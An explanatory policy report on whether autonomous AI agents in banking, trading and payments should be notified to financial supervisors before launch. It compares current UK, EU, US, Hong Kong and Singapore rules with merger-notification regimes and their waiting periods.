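# Pre-deployment notification duties for autonomous AI agents in regulated markets

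## What is a notification duty, and which AI agents could it cover?

A notification duty is a legal duty to give a public authority specified information about an activity before it begins. After filing, the firm can start either immediately or after a fixed waiting period. It does not need the authority's permission, unlike a firm that wants to open a bank or a pharmacy. Companies that plan large mergers must notify competition authorities in this way. In several countries, banks and trading firms have a similar duty to notify their supervisors, the public authorities that oversee regulated markets, about some uses of trading algorithms and outside suppliers.

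No general pre-deployment notification duty appears to exist for AI agents as of December 2026. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions, such as placing an order or moving money, without a person approving each one. Supervisors have begun to doubt that their older rules fit such systems. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to a report carried by the exchange operator Euronext.

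### From liability to licensing

Requiring advance notice is one of several ways to control a risky activity, and it is moderately strict. Liability after harm is a lighter control. If a faulty kettle catches fire, the maker must compensate the owner, but it did not have to tell any authority about the kettle beforehand. Record-keeping duties are somewhat stricter. A food business in the European Union must be able to say who supplied its ingredients, and inspectors see those records when they ask for them, often because people have already fallen ill.

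Under a notify-and-proceed rule, a firm must file information with the authority before it starts, but may start as soon as it has filed. For example, a company must enter a new face cream in an EU database before the first sale. Nobody assesses the cream at that point, but poison centres can use the entry to look up its ingredients if a child eats some.

A notify-and-wait rule bars an activity until a fixed period has passed or the authority has cleared it. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a dietary supplement with a new ingredient must tell the Food and Drug Administration at least 75 days beforehand. Registration puts a firm, person or system on an official list, sometimes with an identifier that it must then use, such as a car's number plate. Licensing bans an activity unless the authority has assessed the applicant and given permission, as with a driving test.

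The ranking is rough. Registering a car takes minutes, whereas a supplement company can lose a season's sales by waiting 75 days, so a waiting rule may well be a greater burden than a register. Waiting and licensing differ most when the authority does nothing. A supplement company that hears nothing for 75 days may start selling, but a learner driver who is never tested may not drive alone. Some notify-and-wait rules require the firm to wait until the authority clears it, and those are close to licensing.

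### Seven features of a notification duty

Rules that are all called notification duties can work very differently. Seven features are enough to describe any of them, and the American supplement rule serves as the example here.

| Feature | The question it answers | New supplement ingredients in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What makes a filing compulsory? | An ingredient that nobody marketed in the US before 15 October 1994, with an exception for some substances already in food |
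| Filer | Who must send it? | The manufacturer or distributor |
| Timing | How long before the activity starts? | At least 75 days |
| Content | What must the filing contain? | The ingredient, the product, the conditions of use and the evidence of safety |
| Effect of silence | What follows if the authority does not reply? | Sales may begin, but silence is no finding that the ingredient is safe |
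| Duty to update | When must the filer report again? | A substantive amendment during the review restarts the 75 days |
| Penalty | What happens to a firm that does not file? | The law treats the product as adulterated, and the agency can go to court to have it seized |

The supplement rule's weak point is that each company decides for itself whether its ingredient is new. A company that wrongly decides its ingredient is not new, whether by mistake or for convenience, never appears in the agency's files. A duty for AI agents would have the same problem, since somebody would first have to decide whether a given system is an agent.

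### Agents, algorithms and chatbots

Trading firms have used automation for decades, but most of it falls outside the definition of an AI agent. A conventional trading algorithm carries out a strategy that people fixed in advance, such as selling 10,000 shares in equal slices until four o'clock and stopping if the price falls by two per cent. It places orders without approval for each one, but it does not choose its strategy. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, makes the same distinction. It describes an agentic trading system as one that would watch the market, adapt its strategy when conditions change and coordinate with other agents, while human managers set only the overall objectives.

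A chatbot that only advises falls outside for the opposite reason. It may range freely in what it suggests, but a person takes the next step. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a move now under way from assistance to delegation. With the right tools and permissions, software that once summarised a file or drafted a reply can update a customer's record or initiate a payment.

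Researchers differ on which systems count as agentic. Aldridge and colleagues include only those that formulate goals, learn as they go and coordinate strategically. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, defines "agentic finance" more broadly, to include semi-autonomous systems that only monitor or support decisions. Neither definition was written for a filing duty, and neither would make a good trigger for one. The narrow definition would exempt an agent that learns nothing and coordinates with nobody but can still empty an account, while the broad one would cover every AI research assistant on a trading floor. The power to act without approval is closer to what a supervisor has reason to worry about. Mills likewise ties an agent's regulatory significance to what it may do, how much it decides for itself and where it needs human approval.

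Product labels are little help in identifying AI agents because, as Mills observes, firms increasingly describe older rules-based workflows as agentic even though they involve little real autonomy. His own test is whether the system decides how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. Systems that pass this test have different degrees of autonomy, which he sorts by the human's role, from operator to observer.

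The tasks that AI agents can complete alone are quickly getting longer. Mills cites measurements by the research group METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that leading models can finish about half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes for models of March 2024 to roughly 12 hours for those of February 2026. Succeeding half the time is not good enough for tasks such as moving someone's pension, so these figures are better evidence of how much work firms will be tempted to delegate than of how much they can delegate safely.

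### What agents do in finance in late 2026

The broadest figures come from the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and other partners. It found that 81% of surveyed firms were adopting AI. Drawing on the survey, Mills adds that more than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying agentic AI, which was effectively absent from related surveys two years earlier. Euronext's report of Breeden's speech gives the share as 52% and describes those firms as "already using" agentic AI. That phrase is too strong, because Mills's wording includes pilots, and he notes that most deployments remain limited in scope and under human oversight. Cambridge Judge Business School's own summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*,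 also describes a wide gap between early experiments and firm-wide use.

Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the American retail broker Robinhood was opening trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers from the last week of September. The customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives instructions in plain English. These can be as simple as buying $200 of Ford stock or as open-ended as a strategy that looks for opportunities overnight. The agent trades from a dedicated account, and the customer can cap how much it trades at a time. Such limits define the agent's delegated authority, meaning the actions and amounts it may commit to without human approval.

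Customers can also make the agent seek final approval before each transaction. The software meets the definition of an AI agent only when this setting is off. A customer can therefore move the same product in or out of scope by changing one setting, which makes it harder to draft a trigger for the notification duty.

According to Robinhood, only about half of one per cent of its customers, just over 150,000, had opened agentic accounts through an earlier, more technical version of the service. Yet by late September agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those accounts made all of those transactions, each averaged around 200 a day, so the count may well include requests other than trades. Rival firms including eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents.

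Roberts found it unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong. Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that following an agent is like following a suggestion from the internet or a friend. In June, before the autumn launch, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets supervisor, on agentic trading by retail brokers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

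Crypto exchanges suit AI agents, and Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, reported that bots were already trading there. The head of the analytics company Nansen told her that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028, though that date is a guess from someone who works in the industry.

Banks have moved more cautiously. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) described NatWest, Lloyds and Starling as preparing trials with retail customers in December 2025, in contact with the FCA. Their plans were fairly modest. Starling wanted a tool to set up standing orders and spending trackers on request, and Lloyds spoke of one day moving savings into tax-free accounts for customers who had agreed beforehand. The FCA expected the first consumer products early in 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026)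 reported that by November the FCA saw firms across the sector moving from experiments to deployment. By then the FCA had also published its expectations of them in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

The use of agents in payments is at an even earlier stage. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post by Munday on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes AI systems that find products, negotiate purchases and execute payments for their users. Breeden said in June that, in practice, agents in commerce typically recommend products. Paying raises harder problems than recommending. Her list of them, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, includes how a user securely authorises an agent to make many transactions and who bears the loss from an erroneous or fraudulent one.

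Professional trading desks are holding back from using autonomous agents. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in that forecast, but other evidence is consistent with it. A week later, Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production, but with limited autonomy. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants or within tight limits on execution.

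Retail customers may currently be using the AI agents with the most freedom to trade, and they are far less able than an investment bank to test or monitor them. A duty that covered only professional trading desks would miss much of the current activity.

### The case for early notice

The first argument for telling supervisors in advance is speed. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that agents bring new risks primarily because they can do things "at pace", and an agent that trades overnight may do damage before anyone reads the log. Many firms may also run their agents on the same model. Mills warns that shared models, data and infrastructure could produce herding and common points of failure across the financial system. Suchitra Nair of Deloitte told Reuters that agents could, for example, read identical signals and shift deposits all at once, which would speed up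 a bank run. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports the same fear about trading. One firm cannot see this risk from its own systems, but a supervisor with a filing from every firm could at least count how many depend on one model. A supervisor who first learns of an agent from an incident also has fewer and less targeted options. The Bank of England is considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market, whereas before launch a supervisor could ask one firm for a lower limit or another test.

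The bank run and the market meltdown are hypothetical scenarios, and the models behind them are new. Gong's framework links infrastructure concentration and agent visibility to systemic risk, but he states that his empirical work does not validate all of it. A practical objection to notification is that a filing describes an agent as it was on the day of filing. Mills points out that a model's performance can drift after deployment and that some models keep learning. He recommends that the FCA build AI-enabled tools to monitor the system continuously, which could catch changes that a single notice would miss. The FCA would still need to know which agents to look for, and filings are one way to get that information.

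## What must firms tell supervisors about AI agents today?

As of December 2026, supervisors mostly learn about AI agents by asking firms or from news of a launch. The closest rule to an advance-notice duty for agents is British, dates from 2001 and does not mention AI. An EU law will require providers of certain AI systems to register before selling them, but only from December 2027, and the duty does not cover trading or payments. US federal bank supervisors have issued guidance that requires no filing, and Hong Kong and Singapore also rely mainly on guidance.

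To make the rules easier to compare, suppose a licensed bank builds an agent that moves customers' savings overnight to whichever account pays the most interest, without asking them each time. Nothing has gone wrong, and the bank wants to know whom it must tell before launch.

### The UK's catch-all duty

Principle 11 of the FCA's rulebook requires every authorised firm to deal openly with its regulators and to disclose anything about itself that the FCA would reasonably expect to know. As the FCA's supervision manual details, a firm must report at once anything that could seriously harm customers or the financial system, including things that may happen in the foreseeable future. The FCA also expects firms to raise plans for expansion that could significantly affect their risk profile early, before committing to them. The manual's examples include a new type of product or service and a material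 outsourcing contract, which has its own notification rules.

The bank with the savings agent should therefore probably tell the FCA. Software that moves retail deposits on its own looks like a new type of service, and it could change how quickly money leaves the bank. But the bank might regard it as a new feature of an existing savings account, and an agent that took over back-office work would not be a product. Principle 11 sets no numerical threshold for notification, does not specify what a notification must contain and imposes no waiting period. A bank could launch the day after telling the FCA, though it would be unwise to do so before answering the FCA's questions.

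Supervisors do punish breaches of this vague duty. In March 2013 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, fined two Prudential companies £30 million in total, partly under Principle 11, because the insurer had not told it early enough about a plan to buy the Asian insurer AIA. The authority had learned of the plan from a leak to the press, and it imposed the fine even though the purchase had fallen through. But a compliance officer deciding whether to report a software release has much less to go on than Prudential did, since a supervisor would obviously want to hear about a multibillion-pound takeover.

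In November, Albu reports, the FCA told firms that its main concern was agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The FCA's stated concerns partly determine what it would reasonably expect firms to tell it, so a bank would now find it hard to argue that the FCA had no interest in its savings agent. This is an inference that the FCA has not publicly drawn. None of the expectations Albu reports is a duty to notify the FCA before an agent goes live.

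The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress. A firm that can do so already has most of the material for a notification, but it does not have to submit that material until the FCA asks. The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise such an agent, how to tell what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

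Technology companies may face a stricter check than banks do. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reported that companies whose products arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or take investment decisions for consumers could fall within financial regulation. A company cannot avoid this by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides what is regulated. A company that needs authorisation must describe its planned business to the FCA before it starts, so the FCA would learn about a start-up's payment agent before any customer used it. The bank in the example already has its permissions and need not apply again because software now does the work, so the firms with the most customers face the weaker check at launch.

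For those firms, the FCA relies on holding people responsible. Rusu told Reuters that the regulator would apply the senior managers regime, under which named executives answer for failures in their area, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Senior managers need regulatory approval before they take up their posts, so the executive in charge of an agent has passed an advance check that the agent has not.

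The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published in July 2026, does not appear to recommend advance notice either. Two of its seven priority recommendations are relevant. One is to secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need authorisation from those that do not. According to Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*, the FCA is considering whether some AI services that help consumers with financial decisions are beginning to resemble regulated advice or distribution. Widening the perimeter to cover such services would require more providers to obtain FCA authorisation before launch. The other recommendation is to monitor the transition to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks to it. As listed, it does not specify whether monitoring would rely on surveys, data requests or filings.

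The FCA and other UK financial regulators already survey AI use every two years, and last published results in November 2024, according to Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution*. Two years is a long gap given how fast the Cambridge survey found agentic AI spreading. The FCA also learns from firms that volunteer for AI Live Testing, a scheme in which they can try out systems with its support. Its page of good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026), draws partly on that scheme. O'Hanlon (2026) reported on 30 November, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, that the FCA has told firms agents need clear limits to protect consumers. A firm can set such limits without telling the FCA what they are.

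### The EU's register

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to register themselves and each system in an EU database, most of which is public, before putting the system on the market or into service. There is no waiting period after registration, so this is a notify-and-proceed rule. The provider must first have the system assessed against the Act's requirements, though for financial systems it generally does the assessment itself. Failure to register can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for most companies, whichever is higher).

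Only two of the Act's high-risk uses are specific to finance. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, with an exception for detecting fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Company loans, car insurance and the savings agent fall outside both, regardless of how much money the agent moves. AI-based trading is not on the list, but trading firms have separate reporting duties, on which ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, has issued a briefing.

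The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose and gives little weight to their autonomy. A credit model that ranks applicants for a loan officer belongs in the same class as an agent that grants the loans itself. The database entry must describe the system's purpose, inputs and operating logic, but it has no field for degree of autonomy. Providers must also upload instructions for use that cover human oversight. A supervisor could probably work out from these how much a system does alone, but would have to read the instructions for each system separately.

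In the private sector, the provider of a system must register it, not the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system counts as its provider and must register it. A bank that uses a general-purpose agent to score borrowers must also register, because the Act treats a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use as its provider. A bank that buys a finished scoring product files nothing. If forty banks rent the same product, the database holds one entry, which does not name the banks. Supervisors worried about many firms depending on one model could not use the database to identify those firms.

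Unlike the American supplement rule, the Act imposes a duty on some companies that decide they are exempt. A provider whose system falls under one of the listed uses, but who concludes that it poses no significant risk, must still register the system and record that conclusion. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025, but the Parliament and the Council kept it. The requirement has little effect in finance, because systems that profile individuals cannot use the exemption, and credit scoring normally involves profiling.

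None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly or public authorities use them. Today, a bank supervisor in Frankfurt or Paris would have to ask lenders whether they let an agent approve loans.

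### American guidance and examinations

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. It replaced guidance from 2011 on how banks should test and control the statistical models they rely on. The Fed issued it on 17 April jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In a footnote, the three agencies say they excluded these kinds of AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". That seems an odd reason to leave something out of guidance on risk, but the agencies may have thought that tests designed for credit models would fit agents badly, and preferred no guidance to the wrong guidance.

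The exclusion makes little difference to advance notice, because banks do not have to file anything even about the models that remain in scope. The agencies describe an inventory of models as common industry practice and note that validation generally comes before first use, but both the inventory and the validation report stay inside the bank. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they may for unsafe practices or breaches of law. The footnote also leaves banks responsible for choosing suitable controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. In its companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. That request would gather industry comments but would not create a running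 record of deployments.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026). It suggests that a bank may classify a system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the framework's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a better starting point for a notification trigger than anything in the AI Act.

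The OCC's framework does not trigger a notification duty, because it does not require banks to do anything. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" document before deployment, and again after a material change, what an agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it could take and when a person must step in. A good filing would contain nearly the same information. The framework describes only internal reporting, apart from what other laws or contracts already require. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. An examiner may therefore ask for a record that the bank had no duty to create.

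American bank supervisors find out about AI agents through examinations, and they have begun to ask about them. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that routine examinations now included questions about AI. In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Six people familiar with the matter said that by October regulators were stepping up their scrutiny further (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

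The size of the bank largely determines whether an examiner hears of the savings agent before launch. Examiners follow the largest banks throughout the year and may well learn of such a project during planning. Small, healthy banks can go 18 months between full examinations. The binding duty to report comes later, after something has gone wrong. Banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape (2026) describes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. Bad transfers that the agent's permissions allowed might not count as a breach.

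*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general were urging Congress to take the opposite approach to federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

Brokers launched trading agents before members of Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about them. The broker Public began rolling out trading agents on 31 March, and Robinhood opened agentic trading in shares on 27 May (Finder, *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*). On 23 June, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. They accepted that agents might help investors make faster, better-informed decisions, but saw serious questions for investor protection, market integrity and brokers' duties (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also asked whether existing securities law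 is sufficient or Congress needs to act (Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities*, 2026).

The letter contained 13 questions and set a deadline of 31 July. Two weeks after the deadline, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) could find no public reply. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a personal blog and doesn't cover private replies or the months since. American brokers must apply to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, before making a material change to their business. The examples in FINRA's definition, which include underwriting or dealing for the first time, concern the kind of business a broker does, so letting customers' software place the orders would not obviously qualify.

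### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's supervisors see more agents before launch than most supervisors do, chiefly because they run trials of them. In August they selected 36 use cases for an agentic AI sandbox, involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners (Cheng, 2026, *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*). The savings agent would be in the sandbox only if the bank had applied and won a place.

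In a June circular on monitoring for money laundering, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, noted that banks with significant local operations had already submitted implementation plans. Banks should keep the plans under review and report progress and new use cases "when called for", according to HKMA (2026).

This is Hong Kong's closest equivalent to advance notice of agents, but it covers only one function, and after the first plan a bank reports only when the HKMA asks. The HKMA is also exploring safeguards for autonomous transactions through Project SAGE (Cheng, 2026, *Know your agent*). *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper in November, but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance.

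The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which supervises brokers and fund managers, plans further guidance on agents. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, described the approach in a speech on 2 November, covered by 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升* (2026). She considers it impractical for people to review every intermediate step. Firms could first give agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work, such as back-office processes, while investment advice, portfolio decisions and trading need stricter safeguards. 新浪网's *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及 负责任的规模化发展仍具挑战* (2026) reported that the SFC's first survey of AI at large institutions also asked about their plans for further use, so the SFC has some advance knowledge of those plans.

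A November 2024 circular on generative AI language models from Hong Kong's SFC encourages firms to discuss high-risk uses, such as investment advice, with the regulator while they are still planning them. Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong’s new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models* notes that the circular applies to private equity firms, asset managers and hedge funds. The discussion is not mandatory, but a firm that skipped it would probably have to explain why if its agent then misadvised clients.

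Singapore's approach relies on records that firms keep themselves. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that expressly cover agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The reliance rating includes autonomy, so the bank would have to assess and record how freely its savings agent acts. The proposal would not require the bank to send that assessment to the authority before launch. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a separate, voluntary framework for agentic AI in all sectors.

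### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations to its members, consulted in June on 12 sound practices for adopting AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) says the first four cover governance of the whole organisation, including the role of the board and senior management. The next six cover risks at different stages of development and deployment, and the last two cover cyber, technology and supplier risks, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*.

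According to XBRL International's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance* (2026), the FSB's consultation covers the particular difficulties of agentic AI and closed on 22 July. Its practices concern how financial institutions manage AI internally, so they would not oblige the bank to tell anyone about the savings agent. They could still make a later notification duty easier to meet, since a firm that tracks its systems from inception to retirement knows what it would have to file.

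### The rules side by side

| Rule or guidance | Who files | Before or after deployment | Is autonomy reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Principle 11 | Authorised firm | Before, if the FCA would reasonably expect notice | No set content |
| UK: FCA expectations on agents, November 2026 | Nobody | No filing | Firm must be able to show it |
| EU: AI Act register, from December 2027 | Provider of a listed high-risk system | Before | No separate field |
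| US: SR 26-2 | Nobody | No filing | Agents are out of scope |
| US: OCC examiner framework | Nobody | Examiners may ask at any time | If an examiner asks |
| Hong Kong: HKMA money-laundering circular | Banks with significant local operations | Plans filed; new uses reported on request | Not specified |
| Hong Kong: SFC circular on language models | Licensed firms, for significant business changes | Early discussion encouraged for high-risk uses | Not specified |
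| Singapore: proposed AI risk guidelines | Nobody | No filing | In the firm's own records |
| International: FSB sound practices | Nobody | No filing | Not to a supervisor |

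## How does merger notification work, and what does the waiting period achieve?

Under merger control, a company that wants to buy a large rival must notify the competition authority and then wait a set period before completing the purchase. None of the rules that now apply to AI agents requires a wait after notification. The United States has run a merger notification system since 1978. Congress later exempted many smaller deals, so economists can compare mergers that were reported to the authorities with mergers that were not.

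### The American procedure

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 created the notification duty because the government often found out about mergers too late. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann) quotes Senator Philip Hart, one of the Act's sponsors, who complained that the authorities had to learn of pending deals from the press and might miss any that the Wall Street Journal missed. Some companies closed doubtful deals quietly and then drew out the litigation. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court.

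Today the parties must report a deal worth at least $133.9 million if one of them has sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other at least $267.8 million. For deals above $535.5 million, the parties' size doesn't matter, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Approves Revised HSR Filing Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). The thresholds change each year with the size of the economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) cites an official estimate that only 15–20% of American deal activity is reportable.

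Buyer and seller each send a form to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which share merger review. The form covers the deal, the companies' revenues by product and any studies they made of the acquisition. The fee runs from $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the deal's price, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*.

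The parties then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. They can ask for early termination, which lets them close sooner. Either agency can issue a "second request" for more information and documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after both sides have substantially complied. An agency that still objects cannot block the deal itself and must ask a federal court to stop it. If it does nothing, the parties may close, but the agencies can still challenge the merger and occasionally do so years later.

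Companies that close a deal before the waiting period ends face penalties of up to $53,088 a day, at the level set in January 2025. They can also break the rule without formally closing. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the oil company EP Energy let its buyer and a sister company take over much of its daily business before the sale was complete. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million. In a case still pending, the Department of Justice accuses the investment firm KKR of altering documents in some filings and failing to make others. The maximum penalty in that case is above $650 million. The agencies received 31 late "corrective" filings in fiscal year 2025. They generally seek no penalty from a first-time offender who forgot to file, reports the mistake promptly and has an acceptable explanation.

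### What the wait is for

Most deals go through the waiting period without an investigation. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in the year to September 2025, and the agencies issued second requests for 41, or 2.1% of the deals in which the law allowed one. In 90.3% of cases, neither agency opened even a preliminary investigation, according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. The agencies took action against 18 deals, including two that the companies had not reported under the Act.

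The wait matters for those few because undoing a merger is much harder than stopping one. Once two companies have combined their staff, customers and factories, a court that finds the merger unlawful may still decline to break up the combined company. The FTC says this happened often before 1976, and that consumers then bore the harm indefinitely. The waiting period keeps the companies separate until the authority has had a chance to review the merger.

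In a recent case, Edwards Lifesciences wanted to buy JenaValve, one of the companies developing a device for a potentially fatal heart valve disease. According to the FTC, the day before signing that deal, Edwards had completed its purchase of JC Medical, the company next closest to approval for such a device. The FTC sued over the JenaValve purchase in August 2025, a court ordered the parties not to complete the deal, and they abandoned it. Because the deal had not closed, JenaValve was still a separate company and did not have to be rebuilt.

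The length of the wait depends partly on agency policy. In fiscal 2020 the agencies granted 861 of 1,133 requests for early termination. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and granted none of the 780 requests made in fiscal 2023. After resuming it in 2025, they granted 265 of 911 requests. During the suspension, hundreds of companies a year therefore waited a month that they would have skipped under the earlier policy, mostly for deals the agencies did not want to investigate.

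### The EU and the UK

The European Commission runs a stricter version. Companies whose turnover exceeds the EU's thresholds must notify and then wait for clearance. In Phase 1 the Commission has 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions, and it clears the great majority of deals at this point. If it has serious doubts, it opens Phase 2, which lasts 90 working days and can be extended to 125. It can prohibit a merger without going to court. The actual delay is usually longer than the official period because companies discuss a draft filing with officials first, in difficult cases for months.

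Merger notification is voluntary in the UK. A team at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks for unreported deals, and the CMA can review them if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million or if the two companies together reach certain shares of supply. It generally has four months from when a completed deal becomes public to open an in-depth investigation. Meanwhile, it can order the buyer to run the two businesses separately, which has much the same effect as a waiting period but applies only to deals that concern the CMA.

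Facebook, now Meta, bought Giphy, a library of animated images, in May 2020 without notifying the CMA. The CMA ordered it to hold Giphy separate, and fined it £50.5 million for failing to report properly on its compliance. In 2022, after an appeal, the CMA issued its final order for Meta to sell Giphy. Meta sold it in 2023 for $53 million, far less than it had paid. The hold-separate order had kept Giphy intact enough to sell, but the process took three years.

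| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies file? | Yes, above thresholds of deal value and company size | Yes, above thresholds of worldwide and EU turnover | No |
| First wait | 30 days | 25 working days | None, unless the CMA orders the businesses kept apart |
| In-depth review | Until 30 days after both sides comply with the second request | 90 working days, at most 125 | 24 weeks, with a possible 8 more |
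| Effect of silence | The parties may close, but a later challenge is possible | Counts as approval | The CMA runs out of time to open an in-depth review |
| Who can block the deal? | A court | The Commission | The CMA |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 a day | 10% of worldwide turnover | 5% of worldwide turnover, for breaking a hold-separate order |

### What happened when small deals no longer had to file

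In 2001 the US abruptly raised its main threshold for reporting mergers from about $15 million to $50 million. This changed which mergers companies had to report to the authorities, but not which mergers were legal. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used the change as a natural experiment, with a sample of more than 57,000 mergers over eighteen years. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing deals above $50 million, which companies had to report both before and after the change, with deals between the old and new thresholds, which they no longer had to report. If the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, a gap that opened between them after 2001 measures the effect of the exemption.

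Notifications of the newly exempt deals dropped at once, and investigations of them fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply among the exempt deals and accounted for nearly all of the increase in mergers. Wollmann concludes that the prospect of review had deterred companies from attempting such deals. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports his estimate that the exemption concentrated over $50 billion of US output within ten years.

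Stapp accepts the design but disputes the alarm that followed. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are very broad. In 52 of 80 old price-fixing indictments that Stapp cites, the code covered at least a hundred times as much business as the market in question. The government also blocked so few mergers (13 a year before the change and 9 after) that the data are too sparse to tell whether the exemption caused the drop. Wollmann wrote that his results do not establish where the threshold should be, since he could not measure harm to consumers.

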